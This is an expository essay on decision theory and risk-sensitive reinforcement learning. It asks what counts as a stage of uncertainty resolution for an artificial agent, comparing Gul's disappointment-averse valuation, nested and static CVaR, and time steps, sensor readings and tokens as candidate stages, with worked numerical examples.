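# What counts as a stage of uncertainty resolution for an artificial agent

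## Compound lotteries and why refusing to reduce them makes stages matter

Decision theory studies how agents choose, or ought to choose, when they can't be sure what their choices will bring. It treats these choices as gambles, which often resolve in steps. A drug company, for example, learns whether a trial succeeded, then whether the regulator approves the drug, then how much the drug earns. A *stage* is a step at which some uncertainty resolves and the agent applies its rule for valuing gambles once. Under ordinary expected utility, the best-known rule, the number and placement of stages make no difference. Under many other rules they matter, so an agent that follows one of those rules needs to know where each stage ends. Economists usually use the calendar to decide this. The designer of an artificial agent, such as a robot or a program built around a language model, needs some other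 basis, and it isn't obvious what that should be.

### Two ways to value a gamble that resolves in steps

A *lottery* is a list of prizes with a probability for each, where the probabilities add up to one. The running example is a ticket that pays one unit, such as a dollar or a point of reward, with probability 1/4 and otherwise pays nothing. The *certainty equivalent* of a lottery is the sure amount that an agent values as much as the lottery. The ticket's certainty equivalent is 1/4 for an agent that cares only about averages and lower for a cautious agent.

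A *compound lottery* is a lottery whose prizes are tickets to further lotteries. Suppose the organiser settles the ticket with two fair coins. If the first lands tails, the ticket pays nothing. If it lands heads, the organiser tosses the second, and the ticket pays 1 on heads and nothing on tails. The chance of winning is 1/2 × 1/2, so 1/4 again, but between the two tosses the holder now knows more than at the start and less than at the end.

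An agent can value the two-coin ticket in two ways. The first is to multiply the probabilities through and ignore the stages. This relies on *reduction*, the principle that a compound lottery is worth the same as the one-stage lottery with the same final probabilities. The second is *recursive evaluation*, which replaces each last-stage lottery with its certainty equivalent, treats that amount as a prize in the stage before, and repeats this back to the first stage. This relies on a principle of substitution, which Dillenberger (2010), in *Preferences for One-Shot Resolution of Uncertainty and Allais-Type Behavior*, calls recursivity. Under this principle, an agent that prefers one simple lottery to another also prefers to have the first in place of the second as a prize inside any larger lottery.

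Under ordinary expected utility, the two methods agree. That theory gives each prize a fixed score, its utility, and values a lottery at the probability-weighted average of the scores. Averaging stage by stage gives the same result as averaging once with the final probabilities. *Two-Stage Lotteries without the Reduction Axiom* (Segal, 1990) shows that recursion and reduction, together with continuity (small changes in a lottery never make its value jump), imply expected utility theory. Either principle on its own is compatible with any preferences over one-stage lotteries. So an agent that keeps recursion but not expected utility must sometimes put different values on two lotteries with the same final probabilities, which differ only in how their uncertainty divides into stages.

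### The ticket under Gul's rule

Gul (1991), in *A Theory of Disappointment Aversion*, added a single number, β, to expected utility. The agent compares each outcome with the value of the lottery itself, and finds outcomes above that value elating and outcomes below it disappointing. Bellini, Maccheroni and colleagues (2025), in *Disappointment Aversion and Expectiles*, restate the rule by defining the value as the level at which expected elation equals (1 + β) times expected disappointment. Setting β = 0 gives expected utility. From here on, β = 1, so a shortfall counts twice as heavily as a gain of the same size. Utility is linear, so a prize of 1/3 has utility 1/3, and β is the only source of caution.

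For a lottery with two outcomes, a better one worth h with chance q and a worse one worth l otherwise, the rule comes down to one formula:

value = (qh + (1 + β)(1 − q)l) / (1 + β(1 − q))

When the ticket resolves all at once, q = 1/4, h = 1, l = 0 and β = 1. The numerator is 1/4, since the losing outcome contributes nothing, and the denominator is 1 + 3/4 = 7/4. The value is therefore (1/4) / (7/4) = 1/7, or about 0.143. At this value, elation and disappointment balance. Winning exceeds 1/7 by 6/7 and has probability 1/4, so the expected elation is 6/28. Losing falls short of 1/7 by 1/7 and has probability 3/4, so the expected disappointment is 3/28, which is doubled to 6/28 because β = 1.

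We value the two coins by working backwards. At the second coin, q = 1/2, h = 1 and l = 0, so the value is (1/2) / (1 + 1/2) = 1/3. The first coin is therefore a fair flip between 1/3 and 0, and its value is (1/2 × 1/3) / (1 + 1/2) = (1/6) / (3/2) = 1/9, or about 0.111.

The value has fallen from 1/7 to 1/9, although the chance of winning, the prize and the agent have stayed the same. Bellini and colleagues show that Gul's agent values a lottery as if the odds of the disappointing outcomes were 1 + β times what they are. Here β = 1, so the odds double. In the one-shot ticket, the odds of losing go from 3 to 1 to 6 to 1, so winning gets a weight of 1/7. In the two-coin ticket, the odds of losing each flip go from even to 2 to 1, so winning gets a weight of 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9. The agent applies its caution twice instead of once, and splitting the lottery into finer stages lowers the value further.

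Because of this gap, an agent offered a sure 1/8 for the ticket refuses if the ticket resolves at once and accepts if it resolves by two coin tosses. Dillenberger calls the amount such an agent would pay to have a compound lottery resolve in a single stage the *gradual resolution premium*. Here it is 1/7 − 1/9, or 2/63. Gul's agent prefers one-shot resolution when β is positive and gradual resolution when β is negative.

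Partial news lowers the ticket's value, but a stage that reveals nothing does not. If the organiser announces a first stage, reveals nothing in it, and settles the whole ticket in the next, the value is still 1/7, because the certainty equivalent of a sure thing is that thing. Dillenberger assumes this as an axiom called *time neutrality*, which says that the agent does not mind when the uncertainty resolves so long as it all resolves at once.

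One reason to use this rule for artificial agents in particular is that many of them learn values by trial and error, raising an estimate when an outcome is better than expected and lowering it when the outcome is worse. Bellini and colleagues prove that if the learner weights downward adjustments by 1 + β relative to upward ones, its estimate converges on Gul's value. A designer could therefore build a Gul agent without choosing the theory, merely by setting two learning rates unequally. The learned value also depends on which stages the agent tracks. A learner that updates its opening estimate only on the final payout should settle at 1/7. One that keeps a separate estimate for the moment between the coins, and updates its opening estimate towards that, should settle at 1/3 for the intermediate estimate and 1/9 for the opening one.

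### What each principle costs

An example in Dillenberger and Segal (2021), *Allocation Mechanisms without Reduction*, makes it hard to call every violation of reduction a mistake, even though reduction looks like plain arithmetic. A hundred doses of vaccine are available for a hundred people. Two doses guarantee immunity, and one dose halves the chance of severe symptoms. The authorities can pick half the people at random and give them two doses each, or give everyone one. A patient's overall chance of severe symptoms is the same either way, yet it would be odd to insist that every patient be indifferent. The example does not completely isolate reduction, because the two schemes also differ in how they treat everybody else.

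Experiments support this, at least for people. Dillenberger describes one in which all subjects had to fix their investment for three periods in advance. Those who knew they would hear the result after every draw invested significantly less than those who would hear only the final total. In another, by Yoram Halevy, about 40 per cent of subjects fitted the pattern of recursion without expected utility.

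None of this means an artificial agent has to do the same. The better argument for recursion in such an agent is that reduction also causes problems, as seen in the Allais paradox, the best-known evidence against expected utility. In the version Dillenberger uses, 95 people chose between a sure 3000 and an 80 per cent chance of 4000, and then between a 25 per cent chance of 3000 and a 20 per cent chance of 4000. In the first choice, 80 per cent took the sure 3000. In the second, 65 per cent took the 20 per cent chance of 4000. More than half did both, which expected utility rules out because the second pair is the first with every chance of winning divided by four.

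Gul's rule with β = 1 reproduces the majority's choices. Under this rule, the 80 per cent chance of 4000 is worth about 2667, less than the sure 3000. The 20 per cent chance of 4000 is worth about 444, more than the 25 per cent chance of 3000, which is worth about 429.

Suppose the agent must plan for a 1/4 chance of reaching the choice between the sure 3000 and the 80 per cent gamble. If it reduces the compound lottery, it values the plan to take the 3000 at 429 and the plan to gamble at 444, so it plans to gamble. But if it reaches the choice and evaluates it afresh, it prefers the sure 3000 to a gamble it values at 2667, and it abandons its plan although nothing unforeseen has happened. If it instead evaluates recursively, it treats the plan to gamble as a 1/4 chance of something worth 2667, which it values at about 381. That is less than 429, so it plans to take the sure 3000 and does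 so when it reaches the choice. However, the same agent would pick the gamble if offered the same final probabilities in a single draw. Stages can therefore reverse an agent's ranking of two options as well as change the values it assigns them.

Chew and Epstein (1990), in *Nonexpected Utility Preferences in a Temporal Framework*, faced a closely related dilemma in modelling saving. Their version of recursion requires that if two plans are alike today and one leaves the agent better off on every branch, the agent should choose that one. Otherwise it may regret its choice tomorrow. Combined with a condition akin to reduction and some less critical ones, this again leads to expected utility, so a model that departs from expected utility must weaken or drop either recursion or the reduction-like condition. Chew and Epstein weakened recursion. They then had to treat a consumer who cannot commit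 to future choices as a series of players at different dates, each taking the later players' behaviour as a constraint. They knew of no direct evidence on which principle to drop and thought both approaches worth exploring.

Three decades later, Safra and Segal (2021) noted in *Large Compound Lotteries* that outside expected utility the rankings from the two methods always disagree, and that choosing between the methods "is not straightforward". They also found that, under certain conditions, the disagreement disappears for almost any pair of compound lotteries if the lotteries are replicated often enough, but this does not help when a lottery is played only once.

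Recursion is useful to a designer in practice because it lets the agent work backwards through a problem one step at a time, a technique called dynamic programming. Klibanoff and Ozdenoren, in *Subjective Recursive Expected Utility*, count this among the main advantages of recursive models. An agent built this way needs its problem divided into steps.

### Where economists get their stages

Economists mostly assume the stages. Kreps and Porteus (1978), in *Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty and Dynamic Choice Theory*, introduced what became the standard object, a dated lottery, and their agent distinguishes between lotteries by when their uncertainty resolves. Pope and Selten (2010), in *Risk in a simple temporal framework for expected utility theory*, give an example. At time 0 someone decides whether to take up a business opportunity that will bring a gain or a loss at time 10. To judge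 it, she needs to know the probabilities and the date, between 1 and 9, at which she will learn the outcome. Learning early lets her plan her spending. If she instead had a two-dollar ticket for a chance at a million dollars, she might want to learn late, so that she can keep hoping. She can also learn gradually, with her probability of a gain changing over several dates until it reaches 0 or 1.

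Caring about when news arrives is different from caring about how it is divided. Dillenberger's example is an anxious student who wants the exam grade as soon as possible, but would rather wait for it than receive the marks question by question. Kreps and Porteus's agent uses expected utility within each date but can still care about dates, because its attitude to risk may differ from one date to the next. Kubler, Selden and Wei (2026) describe the resulting preference for early or late news as a "pure psychic preference", separate from the planning value of learning one's income early. Gul's agent, as set up above, has no such preference and cares only about how many pieces the news comes in and how large they are.

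A *filtration* is a mathematical record of what the agent knows at each time. Two coins have four possible results: heads-heads, heads-tails, tails-heads and tails-tails. Before any flip the agent cannot tell them apart, so all four sit in one block. After the first flip there are two blocks of two, and after the second there are four blocks of one. This sequence of ever finer divisions is the filtration of the two-coin ticket. If the organiser flips both coins behind a screen and then lifts the screen, the filtration goes from one block to four in a single step. *Re-staging* a gamble means replacing one such sequence with another without changing the final probabilities.

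In Klibanoff and Ozdenoren's model, the agent chooses a filtration together with the payout in each circumstance. It can therefore prefer one of two options that have the same payouts in the same circumstances but different filtrations. Klibanoff and Ozdenoren take the set of possible filtrations as given, so they don't need to explain why a particular situation has the filtration it has.

Dillenberger and Segal take their stages from the rules of a procedure. Suppose half the rooms in a dormitory face west and half face east, and a quarter of the students will turn out to prefer west. The college can assign rooms at random and let students trade once they know their tastes. Half the students then draw an east room and are certain to end up satisfied, while the other half have an even chance. Alternatively, the college can draw up a random queue. The first two thirds of the queue are then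 certain to be satisfied, while the last third can get only west rooms and have a 1/4 chance. Either way, a student's overall chance is 3/4. If satisfaction is worth 1 and disappointment 0, then under Gul's rule with β = 1 the trading scheme is worth 5/9 and the queue 4/7, though each has two stages. If everything resolved at once, the value would be 3/5. The value therefore depends on how much uncertainty resolves in each stage as well as on the number of stages. Here the procedure determines that division, because the college announces rooms or queue places before the students discover their tastes.

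Researchers in this tradition disagree about plenty. Pope and Selten, for instance, object that timing should matter less and less as an outcome approaches certainty, and that Kreps and Porteus's rule cannot allow this unless timing has no influence at all. But this dispute is about how to value a lottery with dates attached, and both sides take the dates as given.

### Four tests for a definition of a stage

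An artificial agent has no such agreed list. Dillenberger and Segal touch on the difficulty in a footnote, where they say that someone who submits preferences to an algorithm and learns nothing until the final result appears probably does not see a compound lottery. The algorithm may make many random draws, but the person receives only one piece of news. This reasoning relies on the person being separate from the algorithm and learning the result at a definite moment. When the agent is itself the algorithm, it is much harder to say which of its internal steps count as news to it.

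Suppose a software agent holds the two-coin ticket and the organiser writes both results to a file. The agent might read the file in one operation or in two. If a language model drives the agent, the contents arrive as a sequence of tokens (word fragments), with the first coin's result before the second's. The file might instead hold only a long calculation from which the results follow, so that the agent has all the information from the start and learns the outcome by computing. Or the agent might have nothing to decide until the payout, and the moment between the coins makes no difference to anything it does. Each description suggests a different list of stages, and a Gul agent can value the ticket differently depending on the list, at 1/7 on some and 1/9 on others.

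The four tests that follow come from what would go wrong for an agent whose values depend on its stages. The economists above did not supply them because they had no need to test a proposed definition of a stage.

1. Would two engineers draw the same stages? Give both of them the same agent and the same ticket and let them work separately. If one models two coins and the other a single draw with four results, and the definition permits both, then what the ticket is worth to the agent depends on who wrote the specification.

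2. Do the stages survive changes to the implementation that leave behaviour otherwise unchanged? An engineer may merge two file reads into one, store a result for reuse or move the program to a faster chip. The word "otherwise" matters, since a change of stages can itself alter what a Gul agent does. The relevant changes are those that would make no difference to an agent with a *stage-invariant* rule, one that gives the same value however the uncertainty is divided. If such routine maintenance moves the ticket from 1/9 to 1/7, the definition has tied the agent's values to its plumbing.

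3. Can outsiders alter the stages cheaply? The seller of the ticket can announce the coins one by one or both together, and the choice costs nothing. If the agent's stages follow the announcements, the seller decides whether the agent will give up the ticket for a sure 1/8. Whether anyone can turn that power into a steady profit is a further question, but the power itself is already a reason for concern.

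4. Is there a reason to care about the stages? Someone could declare every tick of the processor's clock a stage, and two engineers with the same clock would agree on the list. It would remain a mystery why the ticket should lose value because the clock ticked between the coins. For a person that interval can hold hope or dread, or a chance to change plans. A definition of a stage for an artificial agent has to point to something in the agent's situation that could matter in a comparable way, or the missing 2/63 is just a by-product of bookkeeping.

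## Sensor readings and time steps as stages

In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from rewards, the agent repeatedly receives a reading from its environment, chooses an action and collects a reward. Each cycle is a time step, and researchers who evaluate risk in stages usually count each time step as one stage. By this convention, a robot goes through two stages if it reads the coins of the two-coin ticket in successive time steps, and one stage if it reads both at once.

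There is a good case for treating sensor readings and time steps as stages. The robot's log records each reading with a time, so engineers can count the steps without inspecting the program. The steps also arguably matter, because each reading gives the agent new information from outside that it can respond to. For example, a robot that finds it has drifted towards a ledge can turn back. If the agent plans backwards from the last step, it also ends up with a plan that it will actually carry out.

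An agent that doesn't work backwards can abandon its plan, as Gul's agent did in the Allais example when it reduced the compound lottery. *Time consistency* rules out such reversals. It requires that if one cost is at least as risky as another in every situation that could hold at the next step, it is at least as risky now. *Tight Approximations of Dynamic Risk Measures* (Iancu, Petrik and Subramanian, 2012) cites a central theorem that every time-consistent measure of risk is a chain of one-step measures. A designer who wants time consistency therefore needs a list of the steps in the chain.

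### The recursion, term by term

A *nested risk measure* applies a measure of risk at every step to the risk values of the next step. For an agent that collects rewards, it looks like this:

value now = r₀ + γρ₀(r₁ + γρ₁(r₂ + γρ₂(r₃ + …)))

The agent already knows r₀, the reward at the current step, so it is outside the brackets. The later rewards r₁, r₂, … depend on future readings. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, scales down whatever comes one step later. Each ρ is a one-step rule that turns a gamble into a certainty equivalent, using the probabilities given the readings so far.

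The calculation starts from the innermost bracket and reduces everything after the next reading to one number for each possible reading. ρ₀ then applies only to the distribution of those numbers. If every ρ is an ordinary average, as with expected utility, the brackets don't affect the result.

The most common cautious choice for ρ is *CVaR*, or conditional value at risk, which averages a chosen fraction of outcomes, starting from the worst. This fraction is called the level. At level 0.1, CVaR averages the worst tenth of outcomes. At level 1 it is the plain average, and as the level falls towards 0 it approaches the worst case. *Catastrophe, Compounding & Consistency in Choice* (2021) gives the recursion with CVaR in every bracket, which researchers call *dynamic* risk. A designer can instead apply CVaR once, to the total reward, which they call *static* risk.

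### What a robot's risk should satisfy

Majumdar and Pavone (2017), in *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?*, imagine a Robot Certification Agency. Before a robot goes to work, its owner must deposit enough money to satisfy the agency that the owner can cover the robot's possible costs. The size of the deposit is the robot's risk. They propose six axioms for any sensible way of setting it:

- Monotonicity: a task that costs at least as much as another in every outcome needs at least as large a deposit.
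- Translation invariance: a sure extra cost raises the deposit by exactly that cost.
- Positive homogeneity: multiplying every cost by some factor multiplies the deposit by the same factor.
- Subadditivity: two robots together need no more than the sum of their separate deposits.
- Comonotone additivity: if two costs always rise and fall together, the joint deposit equals that sum, because neither cost offsets the other.
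- Law invariance: two tasks with the same probabilities of the same costs need the same deposit.

The average, the worst case and CVaR satisfy all six, but the average plus the variance, a popular measure in robotics, does not. Suppose that in four equally likely conditions one controller has costs of 1, 2, 3 and 4, and another has costs of 2, 2, 3 and 4. The first controller's cost is never higher, but its average plus variance is 3.75, against 3.4375 for the second, so a robot that minimizes this sum picks the second.

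These axioms concern a single uncertain cost. For tasks with many steps, Majumdar and Pavone recommend nesting a one-step measure that satisfies the axioms. They admit that the result is "more difficult to interpret" than a measure of the total cost, and they leave open whether a designer can have time consistency without that drawback. The drawback matters for their agency. If the deposit is the static CVaR at level 0.1, the agency can tell the owner that it equals the average cost of the worst tenth of journeys, but a nested deposit has no such simple description.

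Under nesting, the risk measure for the whole journey also loses law invariance, one of the axioms that made the one-step measure attractive. Two journeys can have the same distribution of total cost and still need different deposits because the news arrives at different stages. This is the failure of reduction again. A weaker condition, adapted law invariance, still holds, but it applies only to journeys whose news also arrives in the same way.

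### How a remote loss decides the first move

*Two steps to risk sensitivity* (Gagne and Dayan, 2021) compares three ways of using CVaR over several steps, all at level 0.1. The agent starts in state A. Going left gives a certain reward of −4. Going right gives a reward of 2 with probability 0.9 and otherwise leads to state B. At B, going right gives 0 for certain, while going left gives 1 with probability 0.9 and −2 with probability 0.1.

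In each state, the *fixed* agent recalculates CVaR at 0.1 over the whole distribution of outcomes still to come. From A, going right and then, if it reaches B, left returns −2 with probability 0.01, 1 with probability 0.09 and 2 otherwise, so the worst tenth of outcomes averages 0.7. For going right both times, the worst tenth averages 0. The agent therefore starts out planning to go left at B. But once it is at B, the worst tenth for going left averages −2, so it goes right instead.

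The *precommitted* agent keeps to the plan it made at A. Gagne and Dayan show that this amounts to changing the risk level along the way. The outcomes that follow B make up the entire worst tenth as seen from A, so at B the agent should average over all of them, which means using a risk level of 1.

The *nested* agent works backwards. At B it values going left at −2 and going right at 0, so it would go right, and B is worth 0. At A, the worst tenth of outcomes from going right consists of reaching B, so going right is worth 0, which beats −4. The agent goes right, and if it reaches B, it goes right again, as planned.

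Gagne and Dayan then add a remote danger. Whatever the agent does at B, it moves to state D with probability 0.1. From D it moves to state E with probability 0.1 and otherwise gets 0. At E it loses 5 with probability 0.1 and otherwise gets 0. From B, the probability of losing 5 is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.001.

For the nested agent, the worst tenth of outcomes at E is the loss of 5, so E is worth −5. The worst tenth of outcomes at D is reaching E, so D is also worth −5. By the same reasoning, so are B and going right at A. The agent compares −5 with −4 and takes the sure loss of 4. At A, it therefore gives up a 90 per cent chance of gaining 2 to avoid a one in ten thousand chance of losing 5. If CVaR is instead applied once to the total, at the same level, the plan of going right twice has a value of only −0.005.

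The three agents also behave differently in a simulated gridworld. The agent starts in the top left corner and earns 3 if it leaves on the right, loses 2 if it leaves on the left, and loses 15 if it falls off the bottom. Any move can slip downwards, and moves to the right slip twice as often. At level 0.18, the precommitted agent heads right from every square, even in the bottom row, where it would head left if it had started there. The fixed agent also sets off to the right, but turns back if it slips to a lower row. The nested agent heads left from the start. At higher and lower levels, the three behave more alike.

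We can't tell from human data which form of CVaR is closest to how people choose. Gagne and Dayan fitted all three forms to the choices of 792 people in a two-step gambling task and got equivalent results, because the task is too simple to distinguish them.

### The case for caution at every step

The nested agent's choice is not necessarily a mistake. Du, Wang and Huang (2022) want this sort of caution, and they study it under the name *iterated CVaR* in *Provably Efficient Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*. Their example is an unmanned helicopter whose sensors or controls may fail at any moment, and whose designer wants to be sure that no failure ends in a crash. They recommend static CVaR where bad outcomes only cost money, as in finance, and iterated CVaR where a catastrophe is unacceptable.

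Deng, Khan and Zou (2025), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Iterated CVaR Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model*, describe the practical advantages of iterated CVaR. If the environment's rules stay the same over time, the best policy depends only on the current state and the agent can use it at every step, whereas under static CVaR the agent has to keep track of its history. They also prove limits on how much data an agent needs to learn a nearly optimal policy. The amount grows only polynomially with 1/(1 − γ), which is roughly the number of future steps that count. If the risk level is at least as large as γ, the data requirement is of the same order as for an agent that maximizes average return.

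The same work partly helps with interpreting nested CVaR. CVaR at level 0.1 equals the average under the worst probabilities an adversary could choose if it could raise the chance of any outcome by a factor of at most ten. A nested agent therefore plans as if it faced such an adversary at every step. *Markov Decision Processes with Recursive Risk Measures* (Bäuerle and Glauner, 2020) had already used this kind of link to give nested measures what it calls a global interpretation.

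The adversary also explains the sure loss of 4. The path to the loss of 5 has four steps, each with probability 0.1, and the adversary can raise each of these probabilities to 1. If the four steps were combined into one, the adversary could raise the probability of the loss of 5 only from one in ten thousand to one in a thousand. This interpretation makes clear that every extra step gives the adversary another chance to raise the probability.

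*Actor-Critic Algorithm for Dynamic Expectile and CVaR* (2026) takes the approach further. It presents a method that learns these nested values without a model of the environment and can reuse data from other policies, and it describes this method as the first of its type to do so. The method covers both CVaR and the *expectile*, the value that Gul's rule gives when utility is linear. Engineers can therefore now train, at scale, the nested Gul agent that values the two-coin ticket at 1/9.

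*Insights on Time-consistent Deep Hedging under Elicitable Dynamic Risk Measures* (2026) trains neural networks to offset financial losses and compares nested CVaR with a static benchmark. It notes that a static plan can also count as time-consistent if the risk level can vary over time, much as it does for the precommitted agent above. But finding the right sequence of levels is hard, and the study treats the static plan as a commitment made at the start.

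Deng and colleagues overstate the effect of iterated CVaR when they describe it as "preventing the agent from entering catastrophic states at any point". If a move has a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe at a single step, CVaR at level 0.1 gives the catastrophe a weight of 10 per cent, which a large enough immediate reward can outweigh. A more basic limitation is that the mathematics takes the list of steps as given. *Ergodic Risk Measures* (2025), for example, defines time consistency for a set of probabilities that already has a filtration. These results make a nested agent easier to train once someone has chosen its steps, but they don't show how to choose them.

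### How far nested values stray from the risk of the total

Managers told Iancu and colleagues that nested measures seemed "overly conservative" because they take extremes of extremes. *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2023) also warns that dynamic risk can be much more conservative than static risk. *Is Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Properly Resolved?* (2023) objects that dynamic measures are short-sighted and hard to estimate because they work step by step, while people care more about the risk of the whole process.

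Iancu and colleagues show that when no cost is negative, nested CVaR at level ε over T steps is at most (1/ε)^(T−1) times static CVaR at the same level, and that no smaller factor works in general. At level 0.1, each extra step multiplies this bound by ten.

Gagne and Dayan's remote danger reaches this ceiling. The bound requires that no cost be negative, so we replace the prize of 2 with 0. This changes neither the nested nor the static cost, since the prize lies outside the worst tenth. The path has four steps, so the ceiling is 1000, and the nested cost of 5 is exactly 1000 times the static cost of 0.005.

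The number of steps also affects learning. Du and colleagues' bound on the reward an agent loses while it learns contains the factor 1/√(α^(H−1)), where α is the risk level and H is the number of steps. When α is 0.1, each extra step multiplies that factor by about 3.2, up to a cap that depends on how hard the rarest states are to reach.

The managers were only partly right, though, because nesting can also understate risk. Iancu and colleagues show this with sixteen equally likely outcomes, which the agent reaches in two steps with four branches at each. The level is 3/4, and in the simplest version every cost is 0 or 1. In the first task, twelve outcomes cost 1, with four on each of two first-step branches and two on each of the other two. Static CVaR is 1, because the worst three quarters of outcomes all cost 1, but nested CVaR is 8/9. In the second task, nine outcomes cost 1, with three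 on each of three first-step branches. Static CVaR is now 3/4 and nested CVaR is 1, so the nested agent rates this task as riskier than the first even though it has fewer bad outcomes.

The two-coin ticket can also gain value when the coins are treated as separate stages. Valued once by CVaR at level 0.9, it is worth 1/6, or about 0.167. Valued coin by coin, it is worth 4/9 × 4/9 = 16/81, or about 0.198. Gul's agent, by contrast, values the ticket less when the coins come separately. A designer therefore can't assume that using finer steps will make the agent's valuations more cautious.

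### When the hardware sets the count

In Gagne and Dayan's problem, the agent makes no choices after B. Suppose a robot learns from its camera whether it has reached D or E, and an engineer changes how often the camera reports. The dangers, the rewards and the robot's options stay the same, but the value of going right twice, under nested CVaR at level 0.1, changes as follows.

| Readings after the first move | Value of going right twice | Choice at A |
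|---|---|---|
| Final outcome only | −0.005 | Right |
| B, then final outcome | −0.05 | Right |
| B, D, then final outcome | −0.5 | Right |
| B, D, E, then final outcome | −5 | Sure loss of 4 |

Each extra reading multiplies the loss by ten, and the last one reverses the decision. The readings at D and E can't help the robot, since by then it has nothing left to decide.

The simplest way to move between these rows on a real machine is to change the frame rate. A camera that takes thirty pictures a second produces three times as many steps as one that takes ten. A defender of time steps can fairly reply that a frame with no new information does no harm, just as an empty first stage left the ticket at 1/7. Three identical pictures of an empty corridor leave every value unchanged. But when something is approaching, each frame changes the chance of a collision a little, and a faster camera divides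 the same information into smaller pieces.

Batching can make the number of stages ambiguous. To save power or bandwidth, a sensor may store ten readings and deliver them together. The log can then show ten capture times and one delivery time, so an engineer could correctly count either ten stages or one. A similar ambiguity arises with *action repeat*, a common training shortcut in which the agent holds each action for several frames. A stage could then be one frame or one choice of action.

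When several sensors report at their own pace, the order of their reports can also affect an agent's valuation, and a few milliseconds of network delay can change that order. Suppose one sensor reports the first coin of the two-coin ticket and another reports whether the ticket has paid. Gul's agent values the ticket at 1/7 if it expects the payout report first, since the coin report will then add nothing about the prize, and at 1/9 if it expects the coin report first.

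Two engineers will get the same count from the log only if they have already agreed on what to log and when. Routine maintenance can change the count, and so can anyone who controls the feed. Writing a fixed step into the specification, say one stage every tenth of a second whatever the hardware does, would restore agreement, and adjusting risk aversion to the length of the step might limit the damage from a poor choice. But the designer would still have to explain why the helicopter should guard against one failure every tenth of a second rather than one every second.

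### Comparing one schedule of readings with another

A designer can fix one schedule of readings and never compare it with another only if the agent never has to decide whether to switch on a sensor or wait for a clearer reading. Klibanoff and Ozdenoren point out that any choice about paying for information is a comparison between filtrations, which here are schedules of readings, and their model shows how much one has to assume to make such a comparison.

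Klibanoff and Ozdenoren's basic axioms give a recursive valuation within each filtration, but both the agent's tastes and its probabilities may differ between filtrations. In one example, an agent has an even chance of receiving 9 or nothing, and will also learn an unrelated fact. It prefers the lottery to resolve early if it learns the fact early, and late if it learns the fact late. To exclude this, they add an axiom called Invariance to Irrelevant Information, which says that when the prizes don't depend on the unknown facts, it makes no difference when the agent learns them.

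An agent's beliefs can also depend on when it will learn the outcome. For example, an agent receives 9 if a certain event has happened and nothing otherwise. Its tastes favour early resolution, but it prefers to learn late because it gives the event a probability of 0.8 when it will learn late and only 0.5 when it will learn early. Another axiom, Consistent Beliefs, rules this out by requiring the event to have the same probability under every schedule. With both axioms, a single set of tastes and probabilities applies to all filtrations.

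This theorem uses expected utility within each date, so it doesn't cover nested CVaR, but a designer who compares two camera schedules still needs counterparts of both its assumptions. The robot's attitude to risk must not change because it sees more images of irrelevant things such as wallpaper. Its estimate of the chance of a collision must be the same whether it looks ten times a second or thirty. The condition on beliefs could easily fail in practice, since a prediction model trained at one frame rate may give different probabilities at another. The designer could not then tell how much of a change in value came from the stages and how much from the probabilities.

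Even when both conditions hold, the values of different schedules are comparable but not necessarily equal. Suppose the robot in the table has all its readings switched on and is offered the chance to switch off the ones at D and E. Its best option with them on is the sure loss of 4, while going right with them off is worth −0.05. It would therefore accept a further loss of up to 3.95 to have the two readings switched off, even though taking them involves no loss and can't affect anything it does.

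## Tokens and conversation turns as stages

A language model learns about the world from text and acts by producing more text. A tokenizer splits this text into *tokens*, which may be whole words, parts of words or punctuation marks. Tokens look like natural stages because the model's whole history is a sequence of them, and two engineers using the same tokenizer always get the same count. The other main candidate is the conversation turn, in which the user sends a message and the model replies.

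### Received tokens and sampled tokens

The tokens a model receives can reveal an outcome in steps. Suppose the organiser of the two-coin ticket will report the result in a message that names the coins in order, such as "heads tails". Each word reveals one coin's result, so a Gul agent that counts every received token as a stage values the ticket at 1/9. If the message will only read "won" or "lost", the same agent values the ticket at 1/7. The organiser can therefore change the agent's valuation by changing the wording.

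The agent also seems to have little reason to care about the gap between the words "heads" and "tails". Most language models process an incoming message in one parallel pass before they write anything, so they can't respond to the first word before they have the second.

The tokens a model samples are its own acts. For each new token, the model computes a probability for every entry in its vocabulary, and a random draw picks one, which is added to the text. The draw determines what the model will write, but it doesn't reduce the model's uncertainty about the coins unless the tokens are steps in a calculation. A designer might still want caution about these draws, since one bad token early in a response can spoil everything after it.

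### A risk measure at every token

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-aware Direct Preference Optimization under Nested Risk Measure*, apply a risk measure at each token. Their method, Ra-DPO, extends direct preference optimization (DPO). DPO trains a model on pairs of responses to the same prompt, making the response people preferred more likely and the other less likely, relative to a frozen copy of the original model called the reference model. Ra-DPO is designed to limit how far training moves the model from the reference, because a model that moves too far can lose abilities it had before.

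An earlier method, TDPO, had already moved the comparison from whole responses to tokens, using ordinary averages. Ra-DPO replaces an average with a risk measure Φ, which can be CVaR or an entropic measure based on exponential utility. Write s for the prompt and the response so far, y for the next token, and s + y for the text with that token added. The recursion is:

Q(s, y) = R(s, y) + Φ(V(s + y))

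V(s) = the average of Q(s, y) over the tokens the model might choose

R is the reward for one token, Q is the value of adding y, and V is the value of the text so far. People judge only complete responses, so no one can observe R. Zhang and colleagues therefore rewrite the recursion so that the reward enters only at the end.

Taken literally, this recursion contains no caution. Once the model has chosen y, the text s + y is certain and V(s + y) is a single number, so Φ has no gamble to act on and returns that number. The only randomness is in the choice of y, and the second line takes a plain average over it. The expanded version in the paper's appendix instead puts the choice of the next token inside Φ, so the risk lies in the model's own sampling.

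The formula used in training is more specific. It contains a *sequential risk ratio*, which is a sum over the positions t in a response:

sum over t of Φ(log(π_ref(z | sₜ) / π_θ(z | sₜ))), with z drawn from π_ref

Here sₜ is the text before position t, and π_ref and π_θ are the probabilities that the reference model and the trained model give to a token z. At each position in a response from the training data, the formula measures how much less likely the trained model is than the reference model to produce each token that the reference model might have drawn next. Φ turns the distribution of these values into one number, and the formula adds up the numbers from all positions. If Φ is a plain average, the sum is the sequential KL divergence, a standard measure of how far two models differ.

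Φ therefore assesses a hypothetical random draw from a frozen copy of the model, and the bad outcome is drift from that copy. Neither the draw nor the drift concerns an event in the world. The sum also doesn't compound as nested CVaR did in the robot example, because the number for one position is never used as a prize when evaluating the position before it.

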